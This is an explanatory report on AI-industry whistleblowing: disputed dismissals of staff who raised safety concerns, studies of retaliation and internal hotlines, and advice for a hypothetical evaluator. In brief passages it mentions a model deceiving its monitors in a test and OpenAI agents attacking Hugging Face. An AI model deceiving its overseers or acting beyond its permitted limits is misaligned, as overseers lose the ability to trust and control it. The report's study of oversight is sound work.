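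OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These replies suggest both companies had heard the general concern and partly accepted it. Mills does not mention a formal internal report, and it is unclear how many of the sources were current employees or had objected to a particular decision.

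Some of what they described could support a formal report. For example, an employee who saw a model deceive its monitors in a particular test could send the result to a superior and explain how it might lead to a loss of control. SB 53 covers dangers from a developer's activities, so the model would not have to be on sale. The employee would still have to connect the result to a catastrophe large enough to meet the act's threshold.

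AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously took concerns about AI to journalists. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI says that in each of five cases it describes as a sample, the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. It did not ask the companies, so this is hard to confirm. It also says that xAI's safety team had raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material and that the company did not act on them.

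An employee who speaks anonymously to a reporter may stay hidden from the company for a while, but if the company identifies them, they will have much weaker legal protection than the evaluator has for her email.

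## Cases in which the person who raised concerns was dismissed

In the six disputes below, eight people lost their jobs at technology companies after raising concerns, and each disagrees with the employer about what happened. No court appears to have decided any of them by December 2026. Only two are known to have led to lawsuits, Robert Gruendel's against the robot maker Figure AI and Devin Kim's against xAI. In the other four, the public knows only what each side chose to disclose, and companies rarely say much about a former employee's record.

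| Who | Job ended | Concern | Employer's account | Employee's account | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google | December 2020 | An order to withdraw a paper on the risks of language models | She resigned | Google fired her | No known lawsuit |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | April 2024 | Weak security against spies | He leaked information | His memo to the board was a major reason | No known lawsuit |
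| Robert Gruendel, Figure AI | September 2025 | Robots strong enough to fracture a skull | A change in business direction, then poor performance | Retaliation | Sued in November 2025, no known decision |
| Devin Kim, xAI | September 2025 | Too few safeguards on the chatbot Grok | No comment when he sued | Retaliation | Sued in June 2026, no known decision |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | January 2026 | A planned adult mode for ChatGPT | Discrimination against a male colleague | She denies discriminating | No known lawsuit |
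| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | About 1 October 2026 | Monitoring of models and access for outside evaluators | Repeated mishandling of sensitive information | The stated reasons were a pretext | No known lawsuit |

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. They argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb biases from more text than anyone can check, and write so fluently that readers assume the models understand what they write. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

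Google approved the paper for submission to a conference in October. In November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had objected and why. She offered to take her name off if Google explained the review, and said that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. On 1 December Gebru wrote to an internal mailing list for women in the research group and their allies that writing more documents about diversity was pointless because nothing changed. The next day Kacholia replied that Google would not meet Gebru's conditions and was accepting her resignation. Kacholia said it would take effect at once because sending the email to the list was not how a Google manager should behave.

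Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Gebru had resigned. Gebru said Google had fired her. She has the better case, because she had offered to leave at a later date if they could not agree, but Google chose the date itself and gave its own reason for it.

Dean also said that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias. Members of Gebru's team replied that nearly half of the company's papers went through review with a day's notice or less, so Google seemed to be enforcing a rule it often waived.

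Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 other people signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. Nine members of Congress, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, asked Google for an explanation. Sundar Pichai apologised for the way she had left, without saying that Google had fired her. In February 2021 Google finished an internal inquiry but did not publish the findings. It announced new procedures for sensitive departures, a simpler process for approving research and a link between senior executives' pay and diversity goals. Google did not reinstate Gebru. She and her co-authors published the paper in March 2021.

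On the day Google announced those changes, it also dismissed Mitchell. She had reportedly used a script to search her work messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. The search gave Google a reason to dismiss her that it could state without mentioning Gebru.

California's whistleblower law would probably not have protected Gebru for the paper, because building large and biased language models broke no particular rule. She might have had more protection for her email to the mailing list, since employers cannot legally punish people for opposing discrimination at work. She does not appear to have tested this in court.

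### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, he said that he had written a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom found it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to two or so board members. He said the directors pressed the company's leaders about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

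OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information reported that the company suspected him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, which he called normal practice at OpenAI. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said he was told that he was being dismissed rather than warned again because of an earlier memo about OpenAI's security, which he had shared with board members.

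OpenAI said it appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". It disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the 2023 incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner sent a document outside the company, and an employer can reasonably object to that even if the contents look harmless to the sender. But if OpenAI did tell him that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, the leak alone would not have led to his dismissal. That conversation is the most important evidence in the dispute, and no recording or note of it is public.

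The formal warning is troubling even on its own, because disciplining an employee for telling directors about a serious risk makes it harder for directors to oversee the company. A similar memo would have better protection now. SB 53 requires large developers to cover the security of unreleased model weights in their safety frameworks, so an employee in his position could report a failure to follow the framework as a breach of law.

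### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

Figure AI builds humanoid robots that run on its own AI. Gruendel, who had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety, became the company's head of product safety in October 2024. He filed his complaint in a federal court in northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure calls his claims "falsehoods".

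Gruendel says he found in his first week that Figure AI had no formal safety procedures and no system for recording incidents. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. Early in 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel wrote a second plan and held a meeting about it, which Adcock missed, then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no reply. Gruendel also alleges that his safety meetings with Adcock went from weekly to quarterly, according to *California Engineer at Figure AI Claims He Was Fired in Retaliation* by the McCormack Law Firm, which is not involved in the case.

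In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard the company's robot could hit and calculated that it produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The next day a vice president told him he was getting a $10,000 raise and praised his "continued growth and impact". Gruendel then warned Adcock on Slack that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and says he got no reply. He told Edelberg to move staff away from the robots. One had already malfunctioned and punched a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep.

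His second complaint concerned a detailed safety plan that Figure had shown investors and, he alleges, cut back after they committed their funds. He told leaders that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

Figure dismissed him on 2 September. It told him the reason was a "change in business direction", according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), an article on the robotics site mikekalil.com. After he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for poor performance.

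DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) sets out his three claims, all under California law. He accuses Figure of breaking section 1102.5, which protects reports of unlawful conduct, and section 98.6, which contains the 90-day presumption of retaliation. He also claims wrongful dismissal in breach of public policy. He has a firmer legal basis than most people who warn about AI, because California employers already have to keep their workplaces safe. His warning about staff standing next to the robots falls well within that duty, but his warning about future customers would be harder to tie to a rule that Figure had broken.

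### Devin Kim and xAI

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and moved into a leadership post within months. He alleges that he tried to build safeguards into Grok and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, refused. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Kim, Elon Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba disregarded this. Ba then dismissed Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

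If Kim is right about Musk's wishes, the presentation could have embarrassed Ba in front of his superiors, which would give Ba a motive to dismiss him. That motive would not clear xAI of responsibility, since a company is generally responsible for how its managers treat their staff. But the timing of the dismissal is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kim says he had complained repeatedly, so almost any dismissal date would have followed a complaint. The presentation matters only if Ba knew what Kim planned to say.

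Kim sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX was due to list its shares. He accuses them of retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages. Neither company immediately commented. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had named him its president the week before. The timing of the suit is weak evidence of why he lost his job nine months earlier, though xAI could argue that he chose the date for maximum pressure.

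He says he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. His main legal difficulty may be that a court might see this as a prediction rather than a report of a violation. The evaluator faces the same difficulty when she writes before a launch. His case would be stronger if he could point to a particular feature that he told Ba was already unlawful. SB 53 took effect about three months after he left.

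Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) notes that he sued months after a worldwide outcry over people using Grok to undress others in images. The outcry makes it easier to believe that Grok lacked safeguards, but it does not show why xAI dismissed him. Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) reported that in October a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, testified at a New York City Council hearing about Grok's risks and his own dismissal.

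### Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI

Beiermeister was the vice president in charge of OpenAI's product policy team, which writes the rules for how people may use its products. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. According to The Wall Street Journal, which reported her dismissal in February 2026, she told colleagues that this adult mode could harm users. She also doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers or do enough to block content involving child exploitation.

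OpenAI dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence, for alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She does not appear to have said publicly that she was dismissed over the adult mode.

Outsiders have the least evidence about this case. If a colleague complained about the woman who criticised the adult mode, OpenAI had a legal duty to take his complaint seriously, and he was also entitled to protection from retaliation. Knowing the order of events would help outsiders judge the dismissal. If he complained before she criticised the feature, his complaint would be hard to explain as a response to her criticism. OpenAI would have more to explain if he complained afterwards or worked on the feature.

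Most of what she objected to was a lawful product decision, so California law would give her little protection for opposing it. Her warning about child exploitation is different, because child exploitation material is illegal. OpenAI postponed the adult mode in March 2026, and the Financial Times reported later that month that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. She may therefore have been right about the product, but that does not settle whether she treated a colleague unfairly.

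### The three OpenAI employees dismissed in autumn 2026

Balesni and Korbak worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI had asked the evaluation organisation METR and another group, Redwood Research, to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. On 12 September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access. Less than three weeks later the company dismissed all three.

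Early coverage focused on METR. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, wrote that the three fired employees had allegedly passed information to an outside safety group. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. In it, they denied leaking to The Information the concerns it had reported on 1 September about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with outside auditors. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports their claim that current employees had become afraid to speak.

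Each reported a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it afterwards, but it never did.

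Huo reported that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording implies that some of the mishandling involved that work, which fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard. OpenAI also released an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

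OpenAI had authorised Korbak to talk to METR, so their dispute is probably about whether he shared things he had no permission to share. The written terms of METR's access and his messages, which METR also has copies of, would largely settle this. If the terms were vague, OpenAI would look unreasonable for dismissing him without a warning. If he sent METR something his managers had told him to withhold, OpenAI would have a strong case even if his intentions were good. Wang's account is also easy to check, since the system's logs would show whether she opened the executive's messages after the recruiting work ended, and the IT department should have a record of her request.

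The law gives the dismissed employees less help than public sympathy might suggest. Telling METR about a danger is not a protected report under SB 53, because METR is a non-profit, not a government agency. The employees would need to show that a protected report inside OpenAI contributed to their dismissal. Neither their letter, which they wrote after losing their jobs, nor general outspokenness about safety would be enough. If the evaluator wants an outside expert's opinion on her missing test, she should get written permission first.

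OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot easily publish, because describing someone's misconduct in detail risks a defamation suit and can expose other employees' private information. But it could have given the three a written explanation in confidence. Balesni invited the company to do so and predicted that it would not.

### Leaking, performance or conduct

When an employer accuses someone of leaking, the two sides often agree on what the employee did, for example that Aschenbrenner sent out a document or that Korbak talked to METR. They disagree about whether the company allowed this and whether it would have dismissed a colleague who had done the same thing without criticising anyone. An accusation of poor performance is easier to test because companies normally keep performance reviews. A finding of misconduct towards a colleague may depend on which witness the investigator believed.

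People who raise concerns may also break information rules more often than their colleagues do, because they look for evidence in places they would not normally look and ask outsiders whether their worries make sense. Safety staff already have more contact with outside evaluators. Some of these dismissals could therefore be honest responses to real breaches, even at a company that habitually punishes critics. But a company looking for a reason to dismiss a critic will often find one in the same behaviour, particularly if its security team has searched the critic's messages and file access for signs of a leak.

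Under California's burden-of-proof rules, a court can find that an employer had more than one reason for a dismissal. In public argument, supporters of each side tend to wrongly treat proof of one motive as proof that there was no other.

### What evidence would decide Gruendel's case

Gruendel's case best shows how a court could decide whether a dismissal was retaliation, because his account contains dates and documents that Figure can confirm or contradict. Figure gave him a review and a raise on 29 July 2025 and dismissed him 35 days later. If he made a protected complaint between those dates, as he says, the 90-day presumption of retaliation applies.

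Figure's former head of product safety would want to start his case with the company's two explanations for dismissing him. Figure told him that its business direction had changed, and told CNBC that he had performed badly. Both can be true, for example if Figure reorganised the safety team and kept only its best people. But a jury may wonder why nobody mentioned performance on the day he was dismissed. The first explanation also fits poorly with Figure's move from factories towards homes, where it would seem to need a head of product safety more.

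If Figure cut the post, its records should show when it decided to and who took over the work. A reorganisation plan from June would help the company a great deal, because Gruendel had not yet run his impact tests or sent his most detailed warnings. It would not fully rebut his claim, since he says he had been complaining since his first week. If Figure hired another head of safety in October, the change in direction would look invented.

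To prove poor performance, Figure would need to show that something went wrong after 29 July, or give a good explanation for the praise. It might have one, since managers often settle raises weeks in advance and the vice president who wrote the note may not have understood the technical work. Adcock and Edelberg might have been unhappy about missed deadlines all summer. If so, they probably told somebody, and an email from early July complaining about late work would be stronger evidence than anything they say at trial.

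VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning* reports that, according to Gruendel's lawyer, Figure dismissed him only days after he sent Adcock and Edelberg a safety complaint. The most useful evidence would be what the two men wrote about his warnings at the time. If Adcock told Edelberg to fix the emergency stop, that would suggest he took the complaint seriously, but if either man asked how soon they could fire Gruendel, that would come close to deciding the case. If neither wrote anything, the jury would have to rely more heavily on the timing and on how Figure treated other engineers with similar records.

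Gruendel's claim requires a reasonable belief that the robot was as dangerous as he says, so Figure could lose even if it showed that its robots were safe. His impact measurements would be good evidence that his belief was reasonable, even if another engineer found an error in his calculations.

The public may never see most of these documents, because employers and employees usually settle such cases before trial, often on confidential terms. A settlement would not establish whether Figure's or Gruendel's explanation for his dismissal is correct.

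## How often internal reporting works, and whether to use it first

Nobody knows how often an internal report at an AI company gets a problem fixed. No frontier developer publishes results for its reporting system, and the public cases are a poor guide. The evidence from other industries is better, but most of it concerns fraud and workplace conduct rather than dangerous products.

### The AI cases

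AIWI found more than 70 known whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies. Its *Case Studies* covers the 22 that concern AI safety or the frontier developers. Six involve named people and 16 anonymous ones. AIWI used public material such as news articles and congressional records, and invited the whistleblowers to comment.

When AIWI announced the collection, it said that internal channels had come first in all six named cases and that some change at the company had followed in each. Its own listings weaken both claims. AIWI marks two of the six, the Right to Warn group and Frances Haugen (who disclosed internal Facebook documents), as purely external. It also counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect on the company. For Haugen, it lists scrutiny and new European and British laws as outcomes, but no change made by Facebook. An evaluator who only wants someone to run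 a test would not consider scrutiny or new laws a success.

The whistleblowers have fared very differently. Three of the six founded organisations, and Shane Jones still works at Microsoft. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla in Norway, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but was still unemployed when AIWI wrote.

Even a perfect count of these cases would not give a success rate, because concerns that are resolved privately rarely become public. Suppose 100 researchers emailed their chief executives last year and 90 got a satisfactory answer. The collection would probably include only some of the other ten, and would miss anyone who got no answer and gave up.

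The same problem affects the 16 anonymous cases, which AIWI chose from 30 it had tracked. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* observes that one year of anonymous disclosures outnumbered almost a decade of named cases. Anonymous reporting may well be growing, but the comparison partly reflects how AIWI searched and what it chose to publish. Some of the cases also fit the label "anonymous" poorly. The one about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics relied largely on named people, including an OpenAI employee who objected in public.

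There is even less evidence on whether AI employees trust their internal channels. AIWI has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI does not appear to have published any results or a sample size. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the results may not show whether distrust is general or concentrated at one or two companies.

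The only evidence so far is the interviews and anonymous comments from AIWI's publication campaign, which also have no stated sample size. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. If true, this would be a good reason to skip the training, but it is one person's account of one unnamed company.

### What hotline records show

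The best evidence that internal reporting helps companies comes from a firm that runs reporting systems for other businesses. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Those that received more reports had fewer material lawsuits and paid less in government fines.

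An earlier summary by the two professors, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), gives the size of the effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of an internal reporting system, roughly the difference between an average company and one whose system is fairly busy, was associated with 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9 per cent less in total settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. The professors found no sign that busy internal systems led to more reports to regulators.

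Stubben and Welch conclude that all companies have problems and that reports let managers deal with them early. That would explain why companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, even though more wrongdoing should lead to more of both. Their explanation is plausible, but their data can't rule out that well-run companies both encourage reports and stay out of court. Companies with weaker governance did use their systems less, which fits this second explanation. The researchers also never saw the text of the reports, so they could not check whether any single warning led to a fix.

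More recent figures come from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems and has supplied Anthropic's anonymous channel. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 44 per cent of reports and took 28 days to close a case, a week longer than the year before. They substantiated only 16 per cent of reports of retaliation.

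That last figure is hard to interpret. Many complaints of retaliation may be mistaken, the motive may be difficult to prove, or investigators may be reluctant to find against managers they work with. NAVEX wants boards to check that companies investigate these complaints rigorously. The 44 per cent is more encouraging because it suggests that companies often accept what their employees tell them, although the companies are judging reports about themselves. And 28 days would be far too slow for the evaluator, whose model ships in five days.

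Most concerns probably never enter a formal system. The median organisation in NAVEX's data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees. According to the CFA Institute, the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey found that 45 per cent of American workers had seen wrongdoing and 65 per cent of those had reported it, or about 29 reporters per 100 workers. The figures come from different years and samples, but the gap is so large that most people who report must be telling a manager rather than a hotline.

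### What happens to people who report

In the same 2011 survey, 22 per cent of people who had reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation, which gives a rough rate for ordinary cases. Studies of people who ended up in court or in the newspapers find much higher rates.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases began between 1978 and 2020 and came from 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported to someone outside it. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases with missing information. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only well-known cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded, so their figures don't describe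 a typical internal report.

A much larger study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), uses court documents from 897 employees who reported internally before suing under the False Claims Act. The Act lets private individuals sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered. According to those employees, the company ignored the problem in 60 per cent of cases, tried to cover it up in 10 per cent and opened an investigation in 6 per cent. Companies fired 37 per cent of the employees, and about 20 per cent faced no retaliation.

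These are one side's allegations, and fewer than 30 per cent of the suits ended in a settlement. Employees whose companies had investigated and corrected the fraud would also have had much less reason to sue. The 6 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often companies investigate, although it does reflect what people go through before they give up on internal channels.

Most of the employees in these suits had reported to a direct supervisor or to top management, and very few had used a hotline. This may be because hotlines resolved cases without a lawsuit, or because they did not work. Eugene Soltes, whose research Dey and colleagues cite, tested reporting channels at 250 firms and found obstacles at 20 per cent of them, including wrong phone numbers and broken websites. An employee who plans to use a channel should check beforehand that it works.

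The study people quote most often on the consequences of speaking up is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), which examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 per cent said they had been forced out, fired or given significantly different duties. But there were only 17 such employees, as Dey and colleagues point out.

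| Source | People counted | Share reporting retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| National Business Ethics Survey, 2011 | American workers who had reported wrongdoing | 22% |
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | 57–67% |
| Dey and colleagues | 897 employees who reported internally and later sued | About 80% |
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed large alleged frauds | 82% |

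The rate rises as the samples move from everyday complaints to serious public disputes. The evaluator's risk is probably above 22 per cent, since most workplace complaints don't ask a chief executive to delay a product. It should be well below 80 per cent if her company treats the email as a question about a test rather than the start of a dispute. The studies don't support a much narrower range.

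Dyck and colleagues also found that employees brought 17 per cent of the frauds to light, more than auditors or the SEC did. This is much lower than the 40 per cent that Ganz and Koch cite for whistleblowers, partly because Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever first started the public exposure of a fraud. For Enron, they credited a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, whose memo stayed inside the company. Their measure leaves out warnings that reach the chief executive but change nothing, as well as warnings that stop a fraud without publicity.

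Financial rewards affect who comes forward. In health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. There is no similar reward for reporting that an AI developer skipped a safety test.

Whistleblowing does lasting damage, but less than people tend to assume. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues from the same firms and estimated that their incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower one, five and ten years after the suit. They estimated income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, which is a crude measure. They also found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, of whom just over half had moved to an equal or better job. The average gap between jobs was 1.1 years. A citizen with savings might manage that, but the evaluator could not stay that long between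 jobs on her visa.

### Results of complaints to the government

Employees who complain of retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act have usually lost. The law professor Richard Moberly studied how the Department of Labor handled these complaints in the act's first three years, and found that employees won 3.6 per cent of cases at the first stage and 6.5 per cent on appeal. In *Why Whistleblowers Lose*, Modesitt found no other earlier statistical study of whistleblower claims.

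Those figures are two decades old. Congress has since doubled the time for filing a complaint, and the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in Trevor Murray's case removed one obstacle for employees. A count of wins can also miss employees who settled. Even so, an employee at a listed developer can't rely on the federal process to provide a remedy.

AIWI cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, in which three-quarters of the people who received awards for reporting securities violations had first raised the matter internally. This figure can't show how often internal reports fail, because successful ones rarely reach the SEC. Award recipients are also a tiny minority of the people who contact the agency, which received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people in its 2024 financial year, according to Beri and Baker.

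Journalists see a similarly selected group. A reporter for Transformer wrote that almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with had tried an official channel before approaching the press.

### The argument over going inside first

Companies and many compliance specialists want employees to report internally first because managers can act sooner than anyone else. Welch (2020), in *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, argued that strong internal systems root out problems, while weak ones push employees to report outside. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that good systems catch risks early and stop small issues from becoming crises. The SEC also encourages employees to go to their employer first, though it doesn't make this a condition of an award for most people. (Compliance officers and internal auditors usually have to report inside and then wait 120 days.)

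The case for reporting internally first is stronger in AI than in accounting. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* predicts that most concerns at frontier developers will be raised internally, because research depends on discussion and many of the concerns are less clear-cut than fraud or bribery. If an evaluator can't find a test result, for example, a colleague with access to the right folder could clear it up in ten minutes, while a regulator would have to ask the company.

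The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, gives nearly the opposite advice. It says insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers "are not obligated to report those complaints to the government". That is correct, but it matters most to someone who wants the government to act. The evaluator wants the launch delayed, and the general counsel can help with that even though their duty is only to the company.

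A better reason for caution is that an internal report identifies the person who made it. The company learns that she is unhappy before any outside authority does, and a manager who wants to get rid of her can start collecting complaints about her work. If she instead reports confidentially to an agency, the employer doesn't know whom to punish, at least at first. The Dodd-Frank Act also doesn't protect people who have told only their employer.

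### Testing the 90 per cent figure

Critics of internal reporting most often cite a statistic from Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues looked at eight years of retaliation cases under the Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley Acts and found that over 90 per cent involved people who had reported internally. They concluded that internal reporters "face higher rates of retaliation" than those who go to the government.

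The finding may be accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Comparing the risks requires knowing how many people used each route, including those who suffered no retaliation. Suppose 1,000 employees report misconduct and 100 suffer retaliation, 90 who reported internally and 10 who reported externally. The table shows how the risk of each route depends on how many of the 1,000 chose it.

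| Reported inside | Reported outside | Risk inside (90 cases) | Risk outside (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 11.3% | 5% |
| 900 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 980 | 20 | 9.2% | 50% |

Internal reporters account for 90 per cent of the retaliation in every row, but reporting internally is more than twice as risky as reporting externally in the first row and much safer in the last. The share doesn't show the risk because it also depends on how many people report internally, just as most car accidents involve sober drivers because most drivers are sober.

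The true numbers may be closer to the last row. Posner's *Are Most Whistleblowers Just Rogue Employees Out For a Buck?* describes a survey of 4,600 employees in which only 2 per cent reported misconduct externally. If 2 per cent of everyone who reported went outside, they would be about five times as likely as internal reporters to end up in Kohn's data. That wouldn't prove that going outside is more dangerous either, because people who contact an agency tend to have more serious allegations, and many have already fallen out with their employer. They may also be more likely to hire a lawyer and file a case. None of these studies follows people with similar concerns who chose different routes, which a fair comparison would require.

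Kohn and his co-authors may still be right about the law. In the same article, they suggest that the option of reporting anonymously under Dodd-Frank has helped reduce retaliation against people who report externally, which is plausible. They also want Congress to protect internal reporters better, and the case for that doesn't depend on which route is riskier. However, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* says that Kohn's co-authors work at the law firm he helped found. He also co-founded the National Whistleblower Center, so its warning and his statistic are not independent of each other.

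The evaluator has to decide without knowing her odds. AIWI suggests that insiders ask whether senior management is likely to be unaware of the problem, whether fixing it would go against the company's commercial interests, and how the company has treated others who spoke up. She has good reasons to start inside, since her chief executive may well not know about the missing test and a short delay would cost the company far less than a scandal. If she had seen a message from the chief executive telling the team to skip the test, she would do better to go to the board or the California Attorney General. She can also report internally and to the Attorney General on the same day, since California law protects both routes.

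### Before sending the email

AIWI and The Signals Network, another group that supports whistleblowers, advise getting independent legal advice as early as possible, and AIWI recommends it even before raising anything internally. This makes sense for an evaluator who is about to tell the chief executive that the company may be breaking the law, but not for routine questions such as why a file is missing. The lawyer should read her confidentiality and share agreements before she speaks to the chief executive. AIWI lists lawyers who work for free and funds that help with costs, so she could probably arrange a call within her five days.

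AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service where insiders can anonymously ask independent technical experts questions. It is meant for questions that reveal nothing confidential. She could ask whether developers normally repeat a biological-weapons test for each new model, but not whether her own company's missing result matters.

She should write down what happens on the day it happens, including which records she searched, whom she asked and what they answered. *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*, in National Law Review, describes a survey in which 72 per cent of those who experienced retaliation said it began within three weeks of their first report. A note made that day will be more convincing than her memory two years later, especially if it separates what she saw from what she suspects and includes facts that don't help her.

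The email itself should ask for something that the recipient can grant or refuse. For example:

> This is a formal safety report. Our safety framework requires a biological-weapons test before we release this model. I searched the evaluation records on 4 and 5 March and found no result. Another team may have run the test without my knowing. If nobody has, I believe releasing the model would violate SB 53 and could help someone make a biological weapon. Please send me the result, or hold the release until we have run the test, which takes four days. Could you tell me by noon tomorrow which you will do?

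A reply by noon on 6 March would let the company finish the test on 10 March, the day of the launch, so the chief executive could agree without losing much time. Her lawyer might want to change the sentence about SB 53. An accusation that someone had deliberately hidden the test would be harder to prove and would invite an argument about motives.

She should attach only material the recipients already have permission to see, and she should not copy files without permission. She can name the folder where the result should be, and the chief executive can ask someone to open it.
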